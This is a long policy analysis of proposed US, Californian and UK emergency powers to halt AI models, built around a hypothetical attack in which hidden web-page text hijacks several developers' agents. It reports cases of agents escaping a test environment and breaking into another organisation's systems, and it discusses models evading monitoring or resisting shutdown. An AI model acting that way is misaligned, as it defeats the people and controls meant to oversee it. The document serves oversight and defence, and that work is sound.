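A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The order lapses seven days after that decision if that falls before day 45. A developer that applies on day 1 would be due a decision by day 31, and the order would lapse by day 38. Applying on day 10 could delay the decision until day 40, and the order would then lapse on day 45.

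To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary has to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. The final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If Commerce has published methods for judging such risks, it must also apply them in a technical assessment. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary can issue a second provisional order only if it rests on materially different facts.

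If the secretary does nothing, an order stays in force under the AI Kill Switch Act, because the developer's request counts as rejected, but expires after 45 days under the FRONTIER Act. However, until there is a final order under the FRONTIER Act, courts can hear only constitutional objections to a provisional one, while a developer under the AI Kill Switch Act could go to the appeals court immediately.

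### Developer A

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order A to block the attacker's accounts, stop its own agents or close the whole service, depending on what was proportionate. A's $150 million of damage is above the threshold, and the hijacked agents would count as a loss of control even if they had caused no damage, because they are pursuing an attacker's goal.

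The FRONTIER Act is less certain to apply. Commerce would have to show a material risk that the damage will pass $1 billion, and the $150 million already lost is evidence of that risk but not proof. Only damage to or loss of property counts, so stolen money would qualify and lost sales might not. The AI Kill Switch Act uses a broader term, "economic damages."

A could also dispute that its model is "evading control". The agents have escaped their operator, but only because an attacker took them over. A might say that the danger comes from a criminal and that the model followed the attacker's instructions. Commerce could reasonably answer that the user has lost control either way. Still, the drafters seem to have had in mind models that act on their own, and a few words about hijacked agents would remove the doubt.

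### Developer B

The AI Kill Switch Act does not at first apply to B, because B has had no incident. The Secretary must find that a covered incident "has occurred" and may then order "the covered entity at issue" to act. A's incident does not put B at issue merely because their models share a weakness. An outside expert's demonstration that the attack also works on B's model would be the most useful evidence about B, but it could not trigger an order because it is structured testing, which the bill excludes.

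This protection ends as soon as one of B's agents obeys the hidden text while working for a real customer. Even a harmless case would be enough, because a loss of control does not require damage. The first case might come within minutes of A's customers switching to B, but officials could not use their power until somebody noticed it and told them.

One passage in the bill seems to allow earlier action, but it does not extend the power to issue orders. In writing the rules, the Secretary must consider, but need not adopt, a graduated framework that applies when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. B's untested weakness would fit that description well. The passage concerns the technical means that companies must have ready, and it does not clearly require B to use them.

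Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could act against B on the first day, based on a test, if it judged that B's model threatened a catastrophe. It could skip the notice period if it put its reasons in writing. Here the FRONTIER Act is the better tool for a shared incident, but Commerce couldn't use it for most shared incidents because they wouldn't meet its damage threshold.

### Developer C

C earns too little to be covered by the AI Kill Switch Act. It may also be excluded because a covered company must offer its model through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and a downloadable file may not count. Homeland Security could widen the definitions, since the bill requires it to update them every year and to consider how developers release their weights. But it would have to do so by rule before the emergency. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a model only for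 personal, academic or non-commercial use.

A large cloud company that runs C's model for paying customers might itself be a covered company, because the definition depends on operating a model and offering it to others, regardless of who trained it. The company would also need $500 million of revenue from "such technology". Few cloud companies would qualify if that phrase means C's model alone, but the largest probably would if it means every expensive model they host.

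The amount of computing needed to meet the $100 million test will also change over time, because the test depends on current cloud prices. If an hour on one advanced chip costs $2, a model needs more than 50 million chip-hours to qualify. If the price halves, it needs more than 100 million, and the law will stop covering some models unless Homeland Security revises the definition.

The FRONTIER Act has no revenue test for emergency orders. It covers C if C trained its model with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Publishing weights counts as deployment because the bill defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification. Commerce could therefore order C to take the weights down.

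Old copies are harder to deal with. Commerce's order covers altered versions of C's model, but it binds only C, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act "in concert or participation" with them. A download site that distributes the files for C might fall into that group. Somebody who copied them months ago and has had no contact with C almost certainly would not. The order would therefore not bind most of the people who run the copies. C is also a foreign company, and if it has no staff or property in the United States, it can ignore the fines.

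### One order for several developers

Both bills appear to require a separate order for each developer. A FRONTIER order must identify "the frontier developer" and its "model or models", and the AI Kill Switch Act refers to "the covered entity". Government lawyers could cite the Dictionary Act, under which singular words in a federal law include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise. But the FRONTIER Act's phrase "model or models" suggests that its drafters used the plural where they wanted it.

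The Commerce Secretary could sign three orders on the same evening, but each would need its own reasons, and their timelines would soon diverge. Suppose A asks for a hearing on day 1, B asks on day 10 and C does not ask. Commerce could issue a final order to C on day 11, but might have to wait until day 31 for A and day 40 for B. The final orders would then expire around day 101 for C, day 121 for A and day 130 for B. Unless Commerce lifted or renewed them, C could resume almost a month before B, regardless of which developer had fixed the flaw.

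The $1 billion damage threshold causes a similar difficulty. Suppose officials expect the attack to cost A's customers $500 million, B's $400 million and users of C's model $200 million. The losses linked to each developer fall below the threshold, but their total exceeds it. Commerce could add them together if the attack is a "single incident" to which each model contributes materially. A, B and C would reply, as Alan Woodward said of the Irregular cases, that a shared cause does not make a single incident. Commerce would have a stronger argument than Irregular did, because one attacker is using one method against all three at the same time. The bill does not settle the point, and lawyers should not have to debate it during an attack.

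A single order to a class of developers would require a finding about the flaw instead of about each company. A good precedent is the airworthiness directive, which the US Federal Aviation Administration issues when it finds an unsafe condition in one product that is likely to exist in others of the same design. The directive applies to every aircraft of that design, including those that have flown without trouble. Rival AI models do not share a design in this sense, so the designated body would need tests to show which of them have the flaw. The law would have to let it act on those tests, and the AI Kill Switch Act currently does not.

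The order would also have to describe its targets by their features, for example as every frontier developer whose agents read web pages without a certain filter. The FRONTIER Act already lets Commerce define a restriction by the safeguards a model lacks, so Congress could let it define the developers covered in the same way without rewriting much of the bill. Officials would then have to notify companies they may not have identified, without publishing instructions for the attack.

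Some developers in the class covered by an order will not have the flaw. One might already have a working filter, and a blanket order would punish it for a competitor's weakness. A fair order would exempt a developer within hours if it passed a specified test. Developers that had shut down a model could restart it by passing the same test. Some customers would then move to whichever company finished its repairs first, but keeping a repaired model offline until its rivals catch up would be hard to justify as an emergency measure.

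Congress would also have to say whether such an instruction is an order or a regulation, because one that binds a whole class looks much like a regulation. Under the FRONTIER Act, regulations go through the ordinary federal procedure, which lets the public comment first. Agencies may skip the comment period for good cause, but companies often sue when they do. Adding a sentence to section 8 that expressly allows class orders would be safer.

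### California and the UK

California may create its own emergency power. Recommendations made there in November 2026 include a shutdown proposal, which would not be binding unless legislators made it law. Many leading developers have their headquarters in the state, so a Californian order could reach several of them at once.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown orders, so California might still be able to issue them but unable to demand the reports it would need to decide when to do so.

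A proposed UK amendment would provide for shutting down data centres and AI systems. Including data centres matters in a case like C's, because an order to a data centre could stop copies of C's model that run there, even if C has never had an office in Britain and the customers running them have never dealt with C. The American bills offer no comparably direct way to stop such copies.

Closing a whole data centre could disrupt hospitals and banks whose services may run in the same building. Its owner may also be unable to see which models its customers are using. An order to stop only certain machines or a certain customer's work would do less harm, if the owner could identify them. A British order would have little effect on copies of a model in other countries, as is already the case for regulations that ministers can make under the Civil Contingencies Act.

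### Where the American bills stand

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be in a better position to promote it, because House Democrats elected him in November to their fourth-highest post. Moran co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills.

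The FRONTIER Act began with six sponsors, three from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. After the Hugging Face incident, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for new language on containing models and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, its lead Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

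Instead, the lead Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, began to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she published a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. That would also remove the obstacle to California's reporting rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. None of these changes concerns emergency orders. The full text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the 45-day and 90-day limits and the damage threshold could still change.

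Obernolte has not agreed to the new version, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, enough to pass a bill there. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes there to overcome opponents' delaying tactics, so a FRONTIER Act without Republican sponsors would still need some Republican votes.

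## Who must act in the first hours?

The federal bills name the cabinet secretary who would sign an emergency order. Before anyone can sign one, somebody has to notice the problem, report it and find out which companies it affects. In the first hours, most of the people who can do these things are employees of private companies, and the law requires very little of them.

### What each party can do

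| Party | Before an order | After an order |
|---|---|---|
| Developer where the problem appears | Disable the function, save records, warn others | Obey, tell users, confirm compliance |
| Other developers | Test their own models for the flaw | Obey if the order names them |
| Cloud providers | Isolate a customer's machines | Stop copies that no developer controls |
| Hosts of open-weight models | Remove the file or attach a warning | Keep the file and altered versions offline |
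| Victims | Block the attack, save traces, report it | Check that the attack has stopped |
| Outside evaluators | Try the attack on several models | Test the repair |
| Cybersecurity agencies | Spread warnings, tell public bodies to disconnect | Help check compliance |
| Police | Look for the attacker, obtain records | Continue the investigation |
| Operators of essential services | Switch to a backup, tell officials what they cannot do without | Work without the model |

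The developer has to act first because it holds the records of what its agents did and can switch functions off. California Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations of 18 November also start with the developer. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the state would step in only in cases of grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and only if the company could not or would not act. That condition is hard to apply to developer B, which has not refused to act because nobody has told it about the flaw. Officials would have to warn B and give it a chance to respond before ordering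 it to stop.

California's plans would also involve cloud providers, and would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. A cloud provider can disconnect a customer's machines quickly, but it usually can't distinguish a hijacked agent from one working normally, so it needs the developer to identify which machines to disconnect. Only the customers who run copies of C's model can identify the machines running them, and according to California's report, models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

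A victim may know about an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July, but it cannot stop models that run on somebody else's machines. An outside evaluator with access to several companies' models is best placed to find out whether those models share a flaw, but its contracts may forbid it from telling one client about another.

Hospitals, banks and power companies can often protect themselves by disconnecting an agent and working by hand. Before they switch to a backup, they need to know whether it has the same flaw. Officials need to know what would fail if the model stopped. The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act would make Homeland Security consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. But the developer would not have to notify users until it received an order, which would leave a hospital little time to prepare.

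### What should a developer do before it knows the cause?

A developer should save the evidence before trying to explain it. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) devotes the first six hours to this. Staff secure the logs, record which version of the model was running, save the full sequence of inputs and outputs, and write down what they saw separately from what they think it means. Wherever possible, they also pause access to the affected part of the model while they check whether the behavior repeats. Xiyue presents this as an early proposal meant to attract criticism, but the reasoning is sound, because the company with the best evidence also has commercial reasons to settle on a reassuring explanation.

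A's most fragile evidence is the web page with the hidden text, because the attacker can delete it at any time. Staff should copy the page and record its address and when the agents read it. They should also keep each agent's instructions, actions and filter settings. Isolating a machine from the network, as AISI did in July, is better than switching it off, which erases its working memory.

Saving evidence must not delay containment, because the agents may keep sending payments while someone copies the logs. A can avoid this conflict if its systems automatically save records to a place its agents cannot reach. It can then disable web browsing as soon as it sees that the trouble follows visits to web pages, without knowing exactly why. If that pattern is unclear, A could stop its agents from taking any action and leave its chatbot running. This would stop the payments, though more customers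 would lose a service.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not help much in the first hours. Its duty to preserve a model's weights and operating records starts only when an order arrives, and by then a hurried repair or routine deletion may have destroyed the most useful ones.

Xiyue wants an outside evaluator to examine the evidence between hours 6 and 24, so that the developer doesn't certify its own account. A preliminary report would rank the possible explanations and state how confident the investigators are. On the second day, experts would assess the danger and officials would decide whether to halt the model or warn similar developers. By the third day, the public would need to know whether access had been paused, who was investigating and when to expect more news.

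It makes sense for officials to decide how much disruption society should accept, since that is not a technical question. But waiting until the second day to warn other developers is too slow when they share the flaw. B needs only the hidden text, not a diagnosis, to test safely whether its own agents obey it. A could send the text as soon as it finds it.

### How soon must a developer report?

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, sets the state's current reporting deadline, and its reporting section is available from Counsel Stack. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines in New York's RAISE Act and in the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show they comply with the AI Act.

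| Rule | Status | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Proposed revision of SB 53 | Recommended in November 2026 | 48 hours; 24 hours if catastrophic risk is imminent | California |
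| RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | 72 hours | New York State |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Commerce Department; for the 24-hour report, the police |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending | 15 days | Homeland Security |
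| Ortega's incident regime | Proposed in 2025 | Immediately, and within 24 hours at most | A government agency |

Representative Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

A short deadline doesn't help if the event doesn't count as an incident. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require an injury or death to have already happened. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

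OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. SB 53 did not apply to it, and Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. In August the company, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change would cover conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face case but probably not A's, because A's model is already on sale and its hijacked agents may steal money without exposing confidential information.

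The FRONTIER Act is broader and would require a report on any loss of control, even a harmless one. But the U.S. House text does not define "loss of control", so A could raise the same objection about hijacked agents against this reporting requirement as against an emergency order.

The rules also differ in when the reporting period starts. SB 53 counts from the discovery of an incident. The FRONTIER Act counts from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred, even if nobody there has yet drawn that conclusion. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff found the telltale credentials on 20 July. If every rule had applied from that day, a report would have been due on 21 July under Ortega's proposal, 22 July under California's revision, 23 July under the FRONTIER Act and 4 August under the 15-day rules. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, so even the shortest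 of these deadlines would have changed little.

Ortega bases the 24-hour limit on reporting deadlines in other dangerous industries. US laboratories have 24 hours to report an organism's escape, nuclear plants have one to 24 hours, depending on the event's severity, and airlines must report an accident immediately. A developer's first report would contain only an account of the events, their effects and the steps taken so far. Ortega suggests telephone lines staffed around the clock and named contacts at both the agency and the developer.

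For an attack that spreads within hours, the one-hour nuclear deadline is a better precedent than 24 hours, and a telephone call could meet it. But a nuclear plant can check an event against a detailed official list. AI developers have nothing as clear, so some would report too much. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) includes the sorting of incident information among the choices California has to make in implementing SB 53, and also wants the state to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. SB 53 already lets a developer amend its report, and under the EU's code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Both provisions make it easier to call before the facts are clear.

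In the most dangerous cases, when lives are at imminent risk, the FRONTIER Act gives a developer 24 hours to tell the police, but Commerce, which would issue the emergency order, might not hear for 72 hours. The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the rule on police reports, so a developer could argue that it need not tell Commerce at all. Police can look for the attacker but are poorly placed to judge whether B's model has the same flaw. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to notify both within 24 hours.

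None of this guarantees a warning to B. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Neither has to tell another developer. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office's yearly summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymized. The office's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where the public can also report incidents. A victim could alert the state before A does, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

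### When must a verification organization raise the alarm?

The FRONTIER Act would also license independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess a developer's safety measures. If one of them determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk because the developer has not reduced the danger enough, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who then considers an emergency order. It must make the referral as soon as practicable, and no later than 72 hours after its determination. If the organization took two days to study A's records, the referral could arrive five days after the first alarm.

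Only "very large" developers have to hire a verifier. To qualify as very large, a company and its affiliates must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A developer with revenue of $1.6 billion a year would reach only $4.8 billion and be left out, no matter how much it spent. A start-up that spent $20 billion on training before it had a product to sell would also be left out, as would C, whose revenue is low. A and B could fall short too, even though both are large enough for the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill lets officials raise these thresholds but not lower them. Even the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after Commerce licensed the first one able to take a client.

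If a developer is covered, the referral duty could be valuable because a verifier may act on what a model could do, so it could refer B's model before any of B's customers lost money. A verifier that worked for both A and B might also notice that the same attack succeeds against both. But it would not have to make a referral if it expected the damage to stay below the bill's $1 billion threshold. Testing companies that developers hire directly, as four developers hired Irregular, would have no duty to refer anything unless they were licensed or subcontracted to a licensed verifier.

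### Gaps in detection, escalation and containment

In July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in, the research institute RAND published a study by Somani and colleagues of how prepared governments and developers were for a loss of control over AI. The study brought together findings about warning signs in advanced models, such as deception and self-replication, and assessed detection methods, developers' published safety frameworks and existing means of containment. It identified gaps in plans, but because it dealt with future emergencies, it could not measure how people perform under pressure.

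Somani and colleagues found no agreement about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. They also found that developers' frameworks had no consistent approach to deciding when to escalate a risk to someone more senior or to the government. They judged ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection essential for containment but possibly insufficient.

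The 2026 cases most clearly support the finding on escalation, because OpenAI kept testing despite the warning signs in May and June. The evidence on containment is mixed. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, but Hugging Face and AISI had shut agents out of their systems within days or hours, largely with conventional security measures. Those measures seem to work against current agents if somebody acts on the alert.

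Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures and practice them regularly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting, protect employees who disclose problems and keep track of computing resources. Zhang and colleagues describe China's emergency guidelines, updated in September 2025, which sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A shared scale would help A's night staff decide whom to wake, but they could not use it to find out whether B has the same flaw.

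### Developers A, B and C, hour by hour

Suppose that at hour 0, developer A's monitoring detects unexplained payments by its agents. Nobody has been hurt. Developers A and B have customers in California, New York and Europe, and follow the EU's code of practice. None of the pending bills or recommendations has become law.

After one hour, an engineer at A has confirmed that the payments are real but suspects that a customer chose the wrong settings. A could already save its records and disable web browsing, though no reporting rule requires it to do either. B and C don't know about the attack, and no official does unless a victim has called the police.

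By hour 6, A has found the hidden text and its customers have lost $150 million, so it turns off web browsing. Customers then begin to move their work to B, whose agents read the same pages. What happens next depends on goodwill. A could send B the text, though its lawyers may worry about sharing information with a competitor. It could also call CISA, which could warn other organizations and order civilian federal agencies to disconnect the agents. A's cloud provider could help find affected machines.

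SB 53's 24-hour deadline does not apply, because the attack does not threaten anyone's life. It might have applied if the hijacked agents had been managing patients' medicines. By hour 24, officials may have heard of the attack from victims or journalists, and B has probably discovered the flaw through its own losses. C can release a corrected version, but no rule requires the people who run copies to install it.

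By hour 72, the EU code's two-day deadline has passed, but it applied only if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If the hijacking counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code gives A until hour 120. A's report to New York is due now if the event meets the RAISE Act's definition of a safety incident. California's ordinary deadline would be hour 360, but it probably does not apply because nobody has been hurt. None of these rules requires A to report to a federal agency. If Commerce or CISA were the designated body, it would still learn of the flaw only if A, a victim or another government reported it.

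The delay can be expensive for B. Suppose B loses $5 million an hour from hour 6 until it learns of the flaw and disables web browsing. If A's engineers call B at hour 7, B loses $5 million. If B has to wait for A to report to the government at the deadline, and the government forwards the warning at once, B loses $90 million under Ortega's 24-hour rule, $210 million under California's proposed 48-hour rule and $330 million under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule. B would probably notice the attack within a day or so, so a warning under either of the two longer deadlines might come too late to save it any money.

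A better rule would require A to send the hidden text to the designated body within an hour of finding it, and require the body to forward it immediately to every frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act would provide part of the contact list by requiring developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to name three contacts each, though the bill does not require any of them to answer at night.

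## What powers are needed besides stopping a model?

Once developer A has sent the hidden text to the designated body, an order could stop the hijacked agents at A and B. The order would not show who else has the flaw, repair any model or help a hospital that depends on A's agents. The remaining work depends on how the incident arose.

| Route | What the body has to find out | What it has to make happen | Where its powers run out |
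|---|---|---|---|
| Common flaw | Which models fail the same test | A confidential warning, then a repair at every affected developer | Nobody has found a repair |
| Shared supplier | Which customers the fault has reached | Isolation and repair at the supplier, backups for essential services | The backup uses the same supplier |
| Copied models | Where the copies run | Removal by cloud providers and download sites, protection for likely targets | Copies run on private or foreign machines |
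| Interacting agents | What each company's agents sent to the others | Limits that start at every company at the same time | Some agents run on models that no developer controls |

In all four cases, developers may also have to coordinate before an order arrives, which could expose them to antitrust claims.

### Demanding information

The Irregular cases showed why the designated body needs the power to demand a supplier's full list of affected customers. It also needs each developer to tell it whether that developer's agents obey a specific text.

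The AI Kill Switch Act would grant part of this power. Its emergency orders apply only to the company that had the incident, but the U.S. House of Representatives text lets Homeland Security subpoena testimony and documents, and doesn't limit that power to the same company. Officials could probably demand B's test records on the first day. If B has never tried the attack, it has no records, so a law should also let the body order a test or run one itself.

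A few failed attempts do not clear a model. Suppose the attack works on B's agents 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is

0.95^n.

If an attack works 5% of the time, there is still a 36% chance that 20 attempts on developer B's model will all fail, making it look safe. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 60 attempts, or about 300 if the attack works only 1% of the time. The body should specify the number of attempts, because otherwise B could make too few and report in good faith that it had found nothing.

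Ortega proposes a broader "intelligence-gathering" authority. A government agency could question the model as a user does, get some access to its internal workings, and read the developer's safety documents and the attacker's exchanges with the model. Ortega took the idea from civilian nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. He calls these industries "security-critical" because they pose extreme risks to national security and their worst accidents could kill thousands of people in a short time. Nuclear investigators interview staff and read operating logs, air-crash investigators get flight and maintenance records, and inspectors can enter some laboratories without warning. When Ortega wrote in 2025, the case for counting AI among these industries relied on forecasts, and he conceded that the systems then on sale did not appear to pose much danger.

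These precedents show what access investigators need, but they offer little guidance on how to get it during an attack. In Ortega's worked example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The developer calls the agency after six hours, and the agency begins its detailed investigation 20 days after the report. In a shared incident, the body would need some of that access on the first day, while B's customers are still losing money.

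When agents from different companies disturb one another, the body has to combine the companies' records. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board. If the agents had come from three companies instead, each company's logs would have shown only what its own agents did. To work out which message set off which action, investigators would need logs with matching clocks and a common format. The companies would have to agree on both in advance.

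Victims of an incident also hold evidence about it. A 2022 US law will require about 316,000 organizations, including hospitals, to report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and will let CISA issue subpoenas. The final rules for these duties were still pending in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*.

A body that holds a list of unrepaired flaws in several leading models is an attractive target for thieves, so it should request only the information it needs and delete what it no longer uses.

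### Warning developers, then the public

The body should warn every frontier developer at the same time, because a company that hears first can fix its product before its rivals and take their customers. The warning should include the hidden text, a way to test for the flaw and an effective temporary measure, such as disabling web browsing. An industry group would be a poor substitute for an official list of contacts. The Frontier Model Forum, through which several large developers share safety information, does not include SpaceXAI or any start-ups.

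Private warnings work badly for developer C. It can reach the people who run its older copies only by publishing the warning, which attackers will also read.

Secrecy is also less useful once an attack has begun, because the attacker already knows the flaw and silence only keeps it from imitators. The body could therefore tell hospitals and banks at once which function to switch off, without explaining how the attack works. Some attackers would guess the rest from that advice, but that seems less dangerous than leaving the agents running. When it sends the first warning, the body should also set a date for publishing the technical details, and move it earlier if the attack spreads. Without a fixed date, publication would wait for the slowest developer, and the other developers' customers would stay uninformed until then.

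A company wants to know that it will not be sued for passing on a warning. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies that share technical signs of a cyberattack, and A's hidden text might well qualify. But the law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed an extension to 2035 as part of the annual defense bill, but that the bill was stuck in the Senate in early November.

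### Protecting competitors that coordinate

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and doubt about where the limits lie can delay a call from one developer to another. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that company lawyers cannot approve such contacts quickly and that official opinions often take months. It quotes testimony by the Frontier Model Forum's director that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. The article's authors helped develop a bill on the subject, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as serious, but the testimony is still good evidence that some companies avoid such discussions.

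Antitrust officials are skeptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

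How convincing this is depends on what the companies want to do. A sending B the hidden text closely resembles the technical sharing that federal agencies called acceptable for cybersecurity in 2014. An agreement to disable web browsing until Monday is riskier because it limits what two competitors sell, and courts can treat some such agreements as illegal without examining their effects. Official guidance would reassure A, but it cannot stop a private lawsuit. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes one from September, which accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development in a way that may harm paying subscribers.

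The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would protect both kinds of cooperation. One of the six categories of risk it covers is a substantial loss of an operator's ability to control an AI system, including through malicious activity, which fits A's hijacked agents well. Companies could share information and help one another in good faith. They could also agree to limit a model's use if they first sent the head of the antitrust division written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The bill requires no approval or waiting period, so A and B could act minutes after emailing the notice.

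If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose accounted for only an insubstantial part of their action. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop cooperation likely to increase the danger.

Under the bill, the Justice Department may use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction, so it apparently could not forward the notice to CISA or Commerce. A and B would have to tell the designated body separately. A summary of the bill from Senator Schiff's office (2026) lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts among the things that stay illegal, but the bill itself applies that list only to information sharing. This gap is probably small, because a joint pause would still have to serve security almost exclusively. Congress could close it by applying the list to joint pauses too.

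Senators have tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An emergency power would make the exemption less important, because companies that each obey an order have not made an agreement with one another. They would need the exemption mainly before the order arrives and while their engineers work together on a repair.

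### Requiring a repair

Ortega's second proposed power, a "security-strengthening" authority, would let the agency make all relevant developers improve their safeguards. In the electricity grid example, the agency finds that the criminal used a new jailbreak to get past a safety filter. It writes more prompts that would also have got past the filter, and developers must test their models against these prompts before release.

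In past cases where regulators required repairs across an industry, they took months or years to set the rules. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the US nuclear regulator started a research program that led to new fire rules in 1980. The US aviation regulator announced standards for stronger cockpit doors in January 2002, four months after the 11 September attacks. These cases support a duty to repair known weaknesses across an industry, but not the assumption that officials can design a good repair overnight.

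The body should require a result rather than a method. It could order every developer to pass a set number of tests showing that its agents ignore instructions hidden in web pages, and let B choose between adding a filter, doing more training and switching off browsing. If every company had to install the same filter, an attacker who got past it at one company could get past it at all of them. The body should keep some tests secret so that a developer cannot pass by blocking only the examples it has seen.

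None of the powers described in the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, would clearly let the Commerce Department make developer A share a working repair with developer B. The Act would allow this only indirectly, through restrictions that depend on a missing safeguard. A might refuse to share the repair because it reveals how A's model works, so a law that required sharing should probably also provide for payment.

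### Directing cloud providers

Orders to cloud providers would be most useful when the fault lies with a shared supplier or when copies of a model run outside their developer's control. A provider can isolate specific machines, save their memory for investigators and refuse to rent more computers to a named customer. The order should go to all the large providers together, since a customer that loses its machines at one can rent others elsewhere. An order to only the three largest would leave attackers plenty of alternatives.

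Such an order can easily harm an innocent business, because an attacker may be using its machines. The body should name specific accounts or machines wherever it can and give customers a quick way to report a mistake.

If the cloud provider has failed, it already has strong reasons to restore service, so an order will not make its engineers work faster. The body could still decide whose service returns first. For example, it could require the provider to start with emergency services and hospitals, since the provider might otherwise start with its largest customers.

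### Keeping hospitals running

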